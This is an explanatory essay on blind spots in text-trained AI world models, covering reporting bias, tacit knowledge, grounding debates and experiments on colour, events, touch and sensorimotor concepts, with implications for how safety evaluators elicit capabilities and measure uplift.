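# Blind spots in text-trained world models and what they mean for safety evaluation

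## What a text-trained world model is and what counts as a blind spot

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Developers train it on large amounts of text, from which it learns much about what the text describes, such as which cities are close together or what happens to a glass dropped on a stone floor. A world model is a system's internal representation of how things are and how they change, which it uses to predict what happens next. A world model learned mostly from text is uneven, partly because of reporting bias, the difference between how often things happen and how often people write about them. A blind spot is a kind of knowledge that a model lacks, or has but does not use, in a regular and predictable way, so a single wrong answer is not enough to count as one.

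"Text-trained" is a matter of degree. The leading models of December 2026 also train on images, video and practice tasks, in which a model repeatedly attempts a job such as repairing a program and the training software strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. The label fits these models as long as most of their knowledge still comes from writing. Video of falling boxes adds information that written descriptions leave out, but it doesn't convey how heavy a box feels to someone holding it.

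### How word prediction lets the world in

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) describe training step by step in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that marks a position in a space of many dimensions. It uses the vectors of the preceding tokens to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software then compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more probable in that context. After hundreds of billions of words, tokens that appear in similar contexts have vectors that lie close together.

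That procedure does not refer to rocks or vases, but a model can learn about them because what people write depends on them. In *Language models and the ineffable*, Trott gives the sentence "When the rock smashed into the vase, it broke." Readers take "it" to be the vase, and Trott had assumed that this required physical experience with rocks and vases. Yet some models trained on text alone respond much as people do. A plausible explanation is that a model predicts the rest of such stories better if it internally distinguishes brittle things from hard ones. Trott cautions that text-only models are less sensitive than people to whether an event is physically plausible, and that getting the vase right does not prove that a model has an elaborate picture of the world.

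A network that predicts well might have something much simpler than a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* that a program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and that calling the table a model of the game isn't useful. For an evaluator, the practical difference between a world model and such a table is how they behave on inputs unlike the ones already tried.

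### Two senses of "world model"

To rule out lookup tables, Li and colleagues define a world model by what is inside the network. Take a real stack of boxes, *w*. Someone describes it in words; call that step α. The network turns the description into internal activity; call that step *f*. Now choose a fact about the stack, such as whether it will stand, and write φ(*w*) for the answer read off the real boxes. The network contains a world model of that fact if some function *g* can read the same answer off its activity:

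g(f(α(w))) = φ(w)

The function *g* has to be simple, often just a weighted sum, because a complicated one could compute the physics itself and reveal nothing about the network. Researchers call such a function, once trained, a probe. If an equally simple function could compute the answer directly from the input, the network has not *learned* the model in their sense. This condition excludes more than one might expect, since counts of which words occur together already roughly capture facts such as which capital belongs to which country.

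The other sense comes from research on agents. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) divided an agent into a large network that learned a compressed simulation of its surroundings and a small controller that learned to act using that simulation. A survey with the same main title, *World Models* (2026), similarly defines the term as an internal model that predicts how an environment changes over time and how the agent's actions affect those changes. Systems built to simulate scenes are world models in this sense.

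A system can have one kind of world model without the other. Li and colleagues' definition requires only that a network represent the current state of things, not that it can predict the effects of an action, and they note that a simulator in Ha and Schmidhuber's style need not contain a world model in their sense. For example, a video generator might produce convincing tumbling boxes even though probes find no quantity in it that corresponds to balance. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) says the term has no precise definition and calls the experimental findings mixed. A developer who announces that a product "has a world model" could therefore mean either kind. For a language model under evaluation, the relevant kind is usually the representation inside the network.

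### Knowledge that people have and do not write down

Whatever its internals, a text-trained model can learn only what has left some trace in text. Much human skill leaves little. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi built a theory on the observation that "we can know more than we can tell" (*The Tacit Dimension*). Tacit knowledge is know-how that people do not or cannot fully put into words.

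The sociologist Harry Collins thought the idea of tacit knowledge combined several different things. *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (Collins, 2010) divides it into relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge. For example, the seller of a second-hand bicycle might forget to mention that the chain slips in third gear. That knowledge is relational, because someone could easily say it but nobody has. Knowing how to stay upright is somatic, because the body does it and the rider cannot explain how. Knowing how to ride through traffic is collective, because it depends on a shared sense of what drivers expect and when a rule can be bent, which belongs to a society more than to any one cyclist.

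The three kinds of tacit knowledge differ in how fully words could capture them. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins argues that people can in principle spell out relational and somatic knowledge, but he sees no way to do so for collective knowledge. He adds that real skills nearly always mix all three. A machine can do much of a master baker's work, but judging whether the loaf is good enough still depends on collective knowledge.

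Collins is more optimistic than one might expect about language models' collective knowledge, the area where this account might predict they do worst. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), he writes that neural networks embed themselves in human language in a far more human-like way than earlier AI did, and that in some senses "language contains practice": a person immersed for long enough in the talk of a group can pass for a member under questioning. But he doubts that models get access to the right conversations. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) returns to a case in which gravitational-wave physicists declined to follow up a competently written paper from the fringe of their field because they had never heard of the journal or the author, and something in the style was off. Experts learn to make that sort of judgement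 largely by talking to each other, whereas models train on what people wrote down.

Blind spots of this kind can disappear. In 2023 ChatGPT failed a trick version of the Monty Hall problem, a famous probability puzzle, and about a year later language models were solving it. Collins and Thorne attribute the change to new human writing about the trick or to manual corrections, rather than to better reasoning. Their example doesn't show which explanation is right, since the models changed in many other ways over the same period. Whatever the cause, someone planning an evaluation has to treat a blind spot as specific to a particular model at a particular date.

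### Grounding, and an octopus on the telegraph line

Grounding is the link between a word and the perception, action or experience it refers to. Harnad, who named the "symbol grounding problem" in 1990, illustrated it with a learner who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, in which every definition leads to more unknown words. People escape this loop because they have handled some of the things that words refer to. In *Language writ large*, Harnad (2025) calls this direct sensorimotor grounding and contrasts it with indirect, verbal grounding. For example, someone who has seen horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a sentence. Studies of people born blind suggest that people can learn a lot through verbal grounding, but on Harnad's account it depends on direct grounding, which ChatGPT lacks.

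Writers use the word "grounding" loosely, and Coelho Mollo and Millière count five meanings of it. Two of them cause most of the confusion. Sensorimotor grounding ties a word to sights, sounds and movements stored in the same mind, while referential grounding ties it to the thing in the world. They argue that only referential grounding bears on whether a model's words are about anything, and that adding images or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Because their argument concerns only reference, it gives no reason to think that a text-only model will be good at manual tasks.

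*Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), by Bender and Koller (2020), makes the best-known argument that text can never be enough. In its thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages over an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen either island, but it is very good at statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and replies to A in B's place.

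The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it, the octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it congratulates her because B often did. Finally, when a bear chases A and she begs for a way to make a weapon from a couple of sticks, the octopus cannot help. GPT-2, a language model of the time, answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear question.

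Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate. Training text contains only the expressions, so they argue that no amount of it can reveal the relation. Their analogy is a model that is trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without inputs or outputs, and then asked to run a program. But they acknowledge that some code comes with tests pairing inputs with expected results, and that a learner able to interpret those tests would have partial grounding. Photographs paired with text could help in the same way. The argument, on its own terms, therefore does not straightforwardly apply to the leading models of 2026.

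The main reply is that text carries traces of the world it describes. A and B write what they write because coconuts are heavy and ropes hold, so the patterns in their messages reflect these facts. Bender and Koller partly grant this, accepting that whatever the octopus learns reflects what A and B meant, but they deny that this is enough for it to learn meaning. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) observes that if "meaning" is by definition a link to something outside language, the octopus argument is convincing, and it applies even to a system that has a rich internal model of the world and uses it to interpret sentences. The argument therefore leaves open whether text-trained systems have world models. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, also dispute the definition, arguing that meaning can exist without reference.

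The octopus story also contains a prediction that has not held up well. Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2023 that language models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. Philosophers still disagree about what follows from this. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that referential grounding is the kind at issue but maintains that the problem remains unsolved. Safety evaluators don't need to resolve this disagreement. They need to know whether a person could build the catapult from the answer, and someone trying to build it might find problems that a reader would miss.

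### What a wrong answer about a stack of boxes can mean

A safety evaluation tests whether a model could cause serious harm or help someone else to, or would overlook a hazard it should point out. Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting the model's best performance, through prompts, tools or extra training. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. If 30% of people manage a job unaided and 45% manage it with the model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Trott explains that written tests have a built-in limit, because testers can give a text-only model only what they can put into words, and the model might have learned any of that from text, possibly by a shortcut.

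Suppose three equally heavy boxes, each 40 centimetres wide, are stacked so that each sits 15 centimetres further to the right than the one beneath it. The upper two will tip off, because their combined centre of mass is 22.5 centimetres to the right of the bottom box's centre, and the bottom box extends only 20 centimetres from its centre. The stack looks safe because every box has more than half its width supported.

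A model that answers "it will stand" may not know how balance works. In that case, it has only something like the rule that a box will stand if half its width is supported. Hints, worked examples and room to calculate do not help, and a probe finds nothing in the model's activity that corresponds to balance. But the testers have only failed to find the knowledge, so their confidence that it is absent should depend on how hard they looked.

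A blind spot can also occur when a model has the relevant knowledge but does not use it unless someone asks. The model works out a stack's centre of mass correctly when asked directly. But if a user says they are about to put a lamp on top of the stack and asks which bulb to buy, the model recommends a bulb without mentioning that the stack might tip over. Familiar wording can have a similar effect. Collins and Thorne describe "overshadowing", where a standard problem is so common in print that models give its usual answer even to a variant where that answer makes no sense.

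Sometimes the model has the knowledge and applies it, but its answer is marked wrong because the blind spot is in the test. For example, the question may omit that the boxes weigh the same, so the sensible reply "that depends on the weights" scores zero. Or the answer key itself may rely on the half-width rule and count "it will fall" as a mistake.

In the remaining case, the model appears to succeed, getting full marks on a hundred written problems about stacked boxes, all with measurements. A storeroom worker then consults it about real boxes that she has not measured, one of them half full of books that have slid to one side. She needs the feel of the load shifting as she lifts, which is somatic tacit knowledge, and the model's correct account of centres of mass does not give it to her. A worker in another storeroom can already see that the stack is about to fall. Neither worker does better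 with the model than without it, so the uplift is zero even though the test score was accurate.

These cases call for different follow-up work. More elicitation can show whether a model lacks knowledge or has it but doesn't use it. An independent check of the questions and answer key can expose a faulty test, and only a trial with people can measure how much the model helps them. Testers give false reassurance if they record an unused skill as absent, since a better prompt may bring it out in an afternoon. They raise a false alarm if they treat a perfect score on a written test as proof that the model would help someone in the storeroom.

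## Listing the knowledge that text leaves out

An evaluator can often predict a blind spot before testing by asking what people who write about a subject have no reason to mention. Someone describing a storeroom doesn't note that the boxes are solid, or that the bottom one has to be in place before the next goes on top. The prediction can be wrong, because a model may work out the unstated fact from other things people wrote. Research on reporting bias covers both what writers omit and which omissions lead to errors in models.

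### How often things happen and how often people write about them

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, measured reporting bias in counts from about a trillion words of web text, collected around 2006. "Murdered" occurred 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Was late" was about fifteen times as common as "was on time". "Won the race" appeared 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430 times, although most races have at least as many losers as winners.

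One explanation for what text omits is that people leave out what a listener already knows and talk about what interests them. So a writer would mention that a man has one leg, but not that he has two. There are exceptions. People mention a stranger's brown hair, though it is common, because they care what others look like, and they leave out an unusual scratch on someone's arm because it doesn't matter. The bias also varies with the type of writing. People write least about what they learned by handling things before they could talk, such as the fact that nobody can grab an object that is out of reach.

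Gordon and Van Durme give no formula, but the idea fits on one line. Let *p*ᵢ be the true share of things that have property *i*, and *m*ᵢ the chance that a writer referring to such a thing mentions the property. The share of all mentions that go to property *i* is then

sᵢ = pᵢmᵢ / (p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + …)

A property's share of mentions is proportional to its true frequency times the chance that a writer mentions it. The denominator only makes the shares add up to 100%.

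Suppose 97% of sheep are white and writers mention their colour 1% of the time, while 3% are black and writers mention their colour 60% of the time. Out of 10,000 references to a sheep, 9,700 concern white sheep, and 97 of those say "white". The other 300 concern black sheep, and 180 of those say "black". Black therefore gets 180 of the 277 colour mentions, so anyone who counted only the colour words would conclude that about 65% of sheep are black.

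The formula also works backwards when the true frequencies are known. Gordon and Van Durme report 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes in the United States in 2006, yet plane crashes were mentioned more than twice as often in the web text. Dividing mentions by crashes gives about 7,300 mentions per plane crash and fewer than three per motorcycle crash. The comparison is rough because the web text covers other countries and years, but no plausible correction would remove a difference that large.

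However, a learner can still get the right answer from the sheep text if it accounts for what writers leave out. Writers gave no colour in 9,723 of the 10,000 references, and 9,603 of those sheep were white. A learner that has picked up how readily people mention that a sheep is black can infer that nearly all the sheep with no stated colour are white. Gordon and Van Durme list sentences that reveal unstated facts in a similar way. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. Researchers have to test whether models make such inferences, and they began with colour.

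### Typical colours, 2021 and 2022

In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, asked whether language models inherit this kind of distortion. They had crowd workers rate, from 1 to 5, how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of eleven basic colours. Of these, 198 had one typical colour, as carrots do, and the rest had several or could be any colour. The researchers gave 14 text-only models sentences such as "Most bananas are…" and recorded the probability each model gave each colour.

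The models' colour predictions matched the books more closely than they matched people's ratings. For objects with one typical colour, the average correlation was 0.63 with the word counts and 0.40 with the human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. The best text-only model picked the right colour for 42.9% of these objects. Choosing the colour word that most often came before the object's name in the books gave the right answer for 43.9%. When the researchers used probes to read colours from each model, CLIP, which was trained on images paired with captions, came closer to the human ratings than the text-only models did. Paik and colleagues concluded that training on text alone is inherently limiting.

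That conclusion rested on small models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test on models with up to 540 billion. With five worked examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 model got 82.3% of the single-colour objects right and Google's largest PaLM model got 80.8%. Across all 521 objects, PaLM's agreement with human ratings rose from 0.53 to 0.66 as the model grew, while its agreement with the word counts fell from 0.62 to 0.60. Memorising which colour words appear next to which nouns would not produce that pattern. Liu and colleagues say the larger models may instead have memorised longer passages that state the typical colour.

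In the follow-up, the largest PaLM scored 53.0% on the single-colour objects without worked examples in the prompt, so a tester who stopped there would have underestimated it by almost 28 percentage points. Liu and colleagues also examined ten PaLM errors and found only one clear mistake (red picnic baskets). The other nine seemed to come from ambiguous questions or from the way the dataset was built.

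Colour is probably an easy case. There are eleven possible answers, the objects are common, and people do sometimes write that bananas are yellow.

### Unlikely events and impossible ones

Events are harder, because there are too many combinations of people, actions and objects for each to appear in print. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, tested five models on 1,215 pairs of short sentences and checked which sentence in each pair the model made more probable. Some pairs contrasted a possible event with an impossible one, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". Others contrasted a likely event with an unlikely one, such as a nanny tutoring a boy and a boy tutoring a nanny.

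In Kauf and colleagues' main set, the models chose the possible event over the impossible one in 93% to 98% of pairs, compared with 100% for people's averaged ratings. They chose the likely event over the unlikely one in only 74% to 84% of pairs, compared with 95% for people. This gap would be expected if text almost never describes laptops buying things but gives much less indication of who tutors whom. However, the difference between living and lifeless participants did not fully explain the gap. Larger models did steadily better on the unlikely events, but the largest one tested, with 30 billion parameters, still did worse than people.

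Even the strong result on impossible events proved fragile. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) paired "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake" with the same sentence ending in "explorer". An explorer handing out parking tickets is odd but possible, while "brake" is impossible but closely associated with "car". On pairs like this, all the models they tested did no better than chance at telling the possible event from the impossible one, and often did worse. These were base models, which have had only word-prediction training. Size did not help, since none of the ten models in one family, ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, performed above chance. The test covered only one kind of impossibility, in which a lifeless object does something only a living thing can do, and the English version had 154 pairs.

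Models can tell the two kinds of event apart even when their sentence probabilities don't show it. A sentence's probability also depends on many other things, including how well its words go together. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked at models' internal activity instead. They took the average difference in a model's activity between, say, impossible and improbable sentences, and used it to sort new pairs. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this method matched or beat sorting by sentence probability. It also worked on misleading pairs, including some from the collection that Michaelov and colleagues had used for English.

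In early 2026, a Mastodon user asked four chatbots whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). Advice to walk short distances is common, but hardly anyone writes down that the car has to be at the car wash.

*The Model Says Walk* (2026) compared the probabilities that seven models gave to "walk" and "drive" when the car wash was 100 metres away. Six of the seven favoured walking in all six wordings of the question. Hiding or contradicting the distance moved every model towards driving, so the stated distance was making the models favour walking despite the unstated requirement that the car be at the car wash. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) describes the same failure in Gemini and DeepSeek and calls it salience bias.

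But at least one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had learned the requirement. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), it correctly recommended driving in all 100 trials when the prompt contained only short instructions for structured reasoning. When those instructions were placed inside longer prompts written for a commercial product, it was right in 6 of 20 trials with one prompt and none of 20 with another. An evaluator using either longer prompt would have seen a failure that looked like ignorance of an obvious fact.

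### Whether images fill the gaps

Training on images may not remove reporting bias. Pictures show that bananas are yellow whether or not anyone says so, but vision-language models, which take in both images and text, usually learn from images with captions, and people tend to leave the obvious out of captions too. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) used this to predict weaknesses in these models, and their method is a good one for evaluators to copy.

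The researchers started from the linguistics of conversation. A person captioning a photo writes "a cat and a dog" rather than "a cat left of a dog" because the position seems irrelevant. For similar reasons, the researchers expected few captions to count objects, say what is absent, or place the scene before or after some event. They searched the captions for words that signal this information and checked samples of 100 by hand, since a phrase like "right of way" does not describe position. In LAION-2B, a very large collection of captioned web images, they estimated that 0.1% of captions described a spatial relation and 0.1% a visible absence. By comparison, the word "black" appeared in 3.2%.

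They then tested standard CLIP models by asking them to pick which of four captions correctly said what an object was *not*. The models scored between 11.5% and 13.2%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because they tended to ignore the word "not". Across 32 such models, more computing power helped somewhat with counting and very slightly with negation, but did not help with spatial or before-and-after relations.

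A further experiment suggests that people leave this information out of captions by habit, not because it is hard to put into words. Kamath and colleagues asked people to caption 100 photographs. With ordinary instructions, 2 captions mentioned something absent from the photograph. When the instructions asked for this, 52 did. Extra training on data rich in counting also helped modestly, raising a model's counting score from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after the same amount of training on ordinary data.

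The paper's title claims more than its results support for today's models. The scaling result comes from one family of models trained on public captions. Commercial models from 2024 did far better on several of the same tests, with nearly perfect scores on spatial relations in some cases. However, OpenAI's o1 still reached only 64.7% on negation. The developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't tell whether size, better captions or something else made the difference.

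Image training can also improve a model's answers about pictures without improving its answers about the same things described in text. Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A failure of Imagination*, wrote short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums, with the lines in shuffled order, and asked models to count each shape. Vision-language versions of Qwen 2.5 and Mistral did well when given the finished picture, but when given only the program, they did no better than the text-only models they were built from.

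The researchers then trained a vision-language model to reproduce, from the program alone, the internal activity it would have had if it had seen the picture. After this training, it counted more accurately from text, even for drawings more complex than those it had trained on. A different training method could therefore narrow the gap that the ordinary method had left. For an evaluator, a good score on images is weak evidence of how a model will do on a test given in words.

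Adding more visual description to the training text is not a simple remedy either. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained language models on different mixtures of text, connected them to an image-processing component, and asked them questions about pictures. A little text about how things look was important, but adding more soon stopped helping. Adding code, mathematics and science kept helping until they made up about three quarters of the mixture. The ability to recognise what is in a picture depended more on the later training with images.

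Images and ordinary descriptions contain little information about force. *VLA-Touch* (2025) tested GPT-4o on raw images from a robot's touch sensor. It judged roughness correctly every time, but its success rate was 50% for force and 60% for hardness. When it received force estimates or written descriptions of the touch data instead, those rates rose to 90% and 75%. *TouchBench* (2026) used video of people handling objects while wearing gloves that recorded their grip. A model trained on the video alone answered 67.1% of questions about contact correctly, and one that also received the glove's readings as a table of numbers answered 75.5% correctly. The questions were about comparing recorded events, so the result doesn't show that the model could work out a hidden property such as weight. It shows that text can carry information about force when someone has measured it, but people doing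 a job by feel seldom take measurements.

Descriptions of movement have a similar limit. *How Much Do Large Language Models Know about Human Motion?* (2025) asked models to plan 20 movements for an animated figure. The models were good at breaking a movement into stages but poor at specifying exactly where each body part should be and when.

### An inventory of missing knowledge

The table lists seven kinds of knowledge that text is likely to cover poorly. "Measured" means researchers have counted how often text leaves the knowledge out, tested whether models lack it, or both. "Argued" means there are good reasons to expect a gap, but none of the studies above measured it directly.

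| Kind of knowledge | Why people rarely write it | Can a model infer it from other text? | Test that would show a gap | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious facts | Readers already know them | Often, from remarks about exceptions | Questions that depend on the fact without stating it, in several wordings and prompts | Measured, in text and in models |
| Touch and force | People judge pressure by feel and seldom record it | Partly: text describes materials and effects more often than amounts | Comparisons with sensor readings or human ratings | Measured in models on a few tasks; scarcity in text argued |
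| Exact distance and layout | "Next to" is enough for most readers | Partly, from maps, plans and stated measurements | Layout problems with answers that testers can calculate | Measured, in captions and in models |
| Motion over time | Viewers can see or guess what happens next | The order of stages, usually; exact positions and timing, much less | Requests for positions and times, which testers then animate or simulate | Measured, in captions and in models |
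| Small steps in a procedure | Experts do them without thinking, and authors assume trained readers | Sometimes, from beginners' questions and troubleshooting pages | A beginner follows the model's instructions to the letter | Argued |
| Unpublished failures | Failed attempts earn little credit or interest | Sometimes, from warnings and corrections | Questions based on private records of failed attempts | Mostly argued; the race counts are indirect evidence |
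| Knowledge held in one workplace | Colleagues tell each other, and outsiders have no use for it | Rarely, when it depends on local equipment or habits | Questions that staff write, answer and keep private | Argued |

The rows overlap. A bicycle mechanic who tightens a bolt until it "feels right" uses knowledge of force, carries out a small step that the manual may omit, and perhaps follows a habit of the workshop. In Collins's terms, the feel is somatic and the workshop habit may be relational. If a model's repair instructions fail, an evaluator would need separate tests to learn which kind of knowledge was missing.

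The three rows supported mainly by argument are also the most directly relevant to whether a model can help someone do a skilled job. They are hard to measure because word counts can't detect a failed experiment that nobody wrote up or a step that every author skipped. The counts for winning and losing races show that people write less about ordinary failure, but a lost race is still public, while a failed experiment may be known only to the people who ran it.

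An evaluator can find knowledge that text leaves out by comparing what people do with what they write. Suppose an observer watches a mechanic fit a new chain and records 30 actions, but the printed instructions include only 18. The other 12 are possible blind spots. Some will appear in repair forums or beginners' questions, and a model may infer others from how the parts fit together. A test built from the remaining actions would be much more likely to expose a gap than questions taken from the manual.

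Such a list also depends on the model's training data. If a company trains a model on its own maintenance logs and recordings of its staff at work, the model may contain information about the company's workshop that appears nowhere on the public internet, and a count of public web text will not reveal it.

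## Comparing a model's concepts with human bodily experience

Text contains little information about touch and movement. This matters more if concepts depend on bodily experience than if people can learn most of a concept from language, and psychologists have long disagreed about which is true. Evaluators can adapt the psychologists' experiments by asking people and models the same questions about words and seeing where the answers differ.

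### Two accounts of what concepts are made of

Grounded cognition is the theory that people build concepts from perception, action and inner feeling. It is associated above all with the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou. According to the theory, someone who thinks about a flower partly re-creates the experience of seeing it, smelling it and touching its petals, so a learner who had only read about flowers would have an incomplete concept of them. The idea goes back at least to Aristotle, who claimed in *De Anima* that nobody can think without mental images. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes this intuition as very common among sighted people.

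Critics reply that language carries much of the same structure. People write about red and orange in similar contexts, so a reader could work out that the two are alike without seeing either. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021) tested this by comparing the vectors that text-trained systems had learned for colour words with how similar the colours look to people. The two partly matched, even when the vectors came from simple counts of which words occur together, and vectors from language models matched better. Lupyan and colleagues (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, go further and suggest that language may be a key ingredient in creating human-like intelligence.

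Both sides mostly agree that humans learn from both their bodies and language, but they disagree about how much people could understand with only one of these. Researchers can get partial evidence by studying people who have lacked one of the senses since birth.

### What people born blind know about appearance

The philosopher John Locke argued that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. He thought such a person might learn that marigolds are yellow but believe that "yellow" was a texture.

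Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, gave 20 adults born blind and a group of sighted adults the names of 30 animals on cards. Participants sorted the cards into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. For every pair of animals, the researchers calculated the share of each group that had put both in the same pile. The correlation between the two groups' shares was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and 0.35 for colour.

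Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. For example, their blind participants treated bats as having the skin texture of mammals but the shape of birds. This strategy works for feathers and fur but fails for colour, because polar bears, sheep and swans have little in common except being white. If blind people instead learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should agree with sighted people most on colour, because it was the easiest feature to describe. Sighted participants used the fewest and most consistent words for their colour piles.

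Later work found that people born blind know more about colour than the card sorting might suggest. A National Eye Institute summary, *Johns Hopkins upends adage that blind people lack deep knowledge* (2021), describes people born blind who understood that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025), in *Learning about color from language*, note that many people born blind associate colours with adjectives, such as red with "hot", much as sighted people do. But people do not always use what they know. In an earlier experiment cited by Kim and colleagues, blind participants gave colour less weight than sighted participants did when judging how similar two objects were, even if they could correctly report that bananas are yellow.

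Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked blind adults, sighted adults and a text-only version of GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. Having many colours helps half of the objects do their job, as with a fairy tale book, but not the other half, which includes an instruction manual. Both groups of people and the model gave more colours to objects like the fairy tale book. Individual sighted people's answers correlated with the average of a separate sighted group at 0.72, and blind people's at 0.59. GPT-4's correlation with individuals in both groups averaged about 0.5.

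People and models can reach similar answers in different ways. A blind participant reasoned from a fairy tale book's purpose, explaining that its colours grab a child's attention. GPT-4 justified its answer about manuals with "Most I've seen usually have a base color", wording it presumably learned from people who had seen manuals. Hauptman and colleagues point out that a model can also store far more stated facts than a person can remember. For example, GPT-4 gives "pink" as the colour of axolotls, while in one study only half the blind participants said that bananas are yellow. It is an open question whether GPT-4 also reasons from an object's purpose.

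The evidence from blindness therefore supports the critics' claim, against grounded cognition, that a learner can acquire a good deal of visual knowledge without vision. It is much weaker evidence about learning without a body, because people born blind can still learn about a banana by peeling it and feeling its weight, which a text-only model cannot do. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind and sighted people expressed words in silent gestures. Blind people gestured less often for animals and for objects too large or fixed to handle, but the groups did not differ for objects that people can pick up and use.

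### Xu and colleagues' comparison of 4,442 words

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to touch, smell, movement and several other kinds of experience. It used two large sets of human ratings, which have about 4,442 words in common. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine each one is. For the Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience a word's meaning through actions of five parts of the body and through six senses, including interoception, the perception of states inside the body such as hunger.

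The researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro nearly the same instructions as the human raters, and ran each model four times. Because the models' responses stated that they had no bodies and could not experience anything, the researchers changed "to what extent do you experience" to "to what extent do human beings experience". With that wording, the test measures a model's knowledge of human experience, which is usually what an evaluator needs to measure.

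The researchers first correlated the models' ratings with people's average ratings for each quality. A high correlation means that a model and people ranked the words similarly, for example from least to most pleasant. GPT-4's correlation was 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions of the hand and arm. Correlations tended to fall from emotion to the senses to bodily action, with exceptions such as excitement, at only 0.64.

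People also disagree with each other, so a fair standard is how well one person's ratings match another's. Xu and colleagues tested whether each model matched individual people less closely than people matched one another. In 16 of 28 comparisons on non-sensorimotor qualities, they found no evidence that the model did worse. The same was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement, and all six were for GPT-4.

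Rating each quality separately can hide how words relate to each other. Pasta and roses both have a noticeable smell, but pasta is much more like noodles once taste and appearance count too. The researchers therefore treated each word's ratings as a point in space and measured the distance between every pair of words. If *x* and *y* are two words with ratings on *n* qualities, the distance between them is

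d(x, y) = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²]

Representational similarity analysis shows whether a model groups words as people do. It calculates the distance between every pair of words, once from a person's ratings and once from a model's, and then correlates the two lists.

Agreement was again highest for the non-sensorimotor qualities. It was consistently lower for movement, but the drop for the senses varied a lot by developer. For OpenAI's two models, the correlation was about 0.02 lower for the senses and about 0.21 lower for movement. For Google's two models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both the senses and movement, with no clear difference between the two.

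Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the weakness in movement. People may describe movements less often than sights and sounds, which would be reporting bias, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. In support of the second, they cite evidence that damage to the motor cortex, a brain area that controls movement, impairs the processing of action words. Their data cannot separate the two explanations, because a text-trained model has no body and may also have seen too few descriptions of movement.

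The two models trained on images as well as text, GPT-4 and Gemini, did better on vision than their text-only predecessors, and also on related qualities such as touch and ease of imagining. How closely a quality was related to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in how much GPT-4 improved on it, and 26% for Gemini. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and the researchers present this analysis as a pilot. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) found no advantage for image-trained models over text-only ones in its own tests of sensory knowledge.

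All four models are now old, and the researchers collected the ratings from OpenAI's models in May and June 2023. They report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model, performed about as well as GPT-4. An evaluator can reuse the method, but the scores are weak evidence of how a model from late 2026 would perform.

### Human-like concepts from text alone

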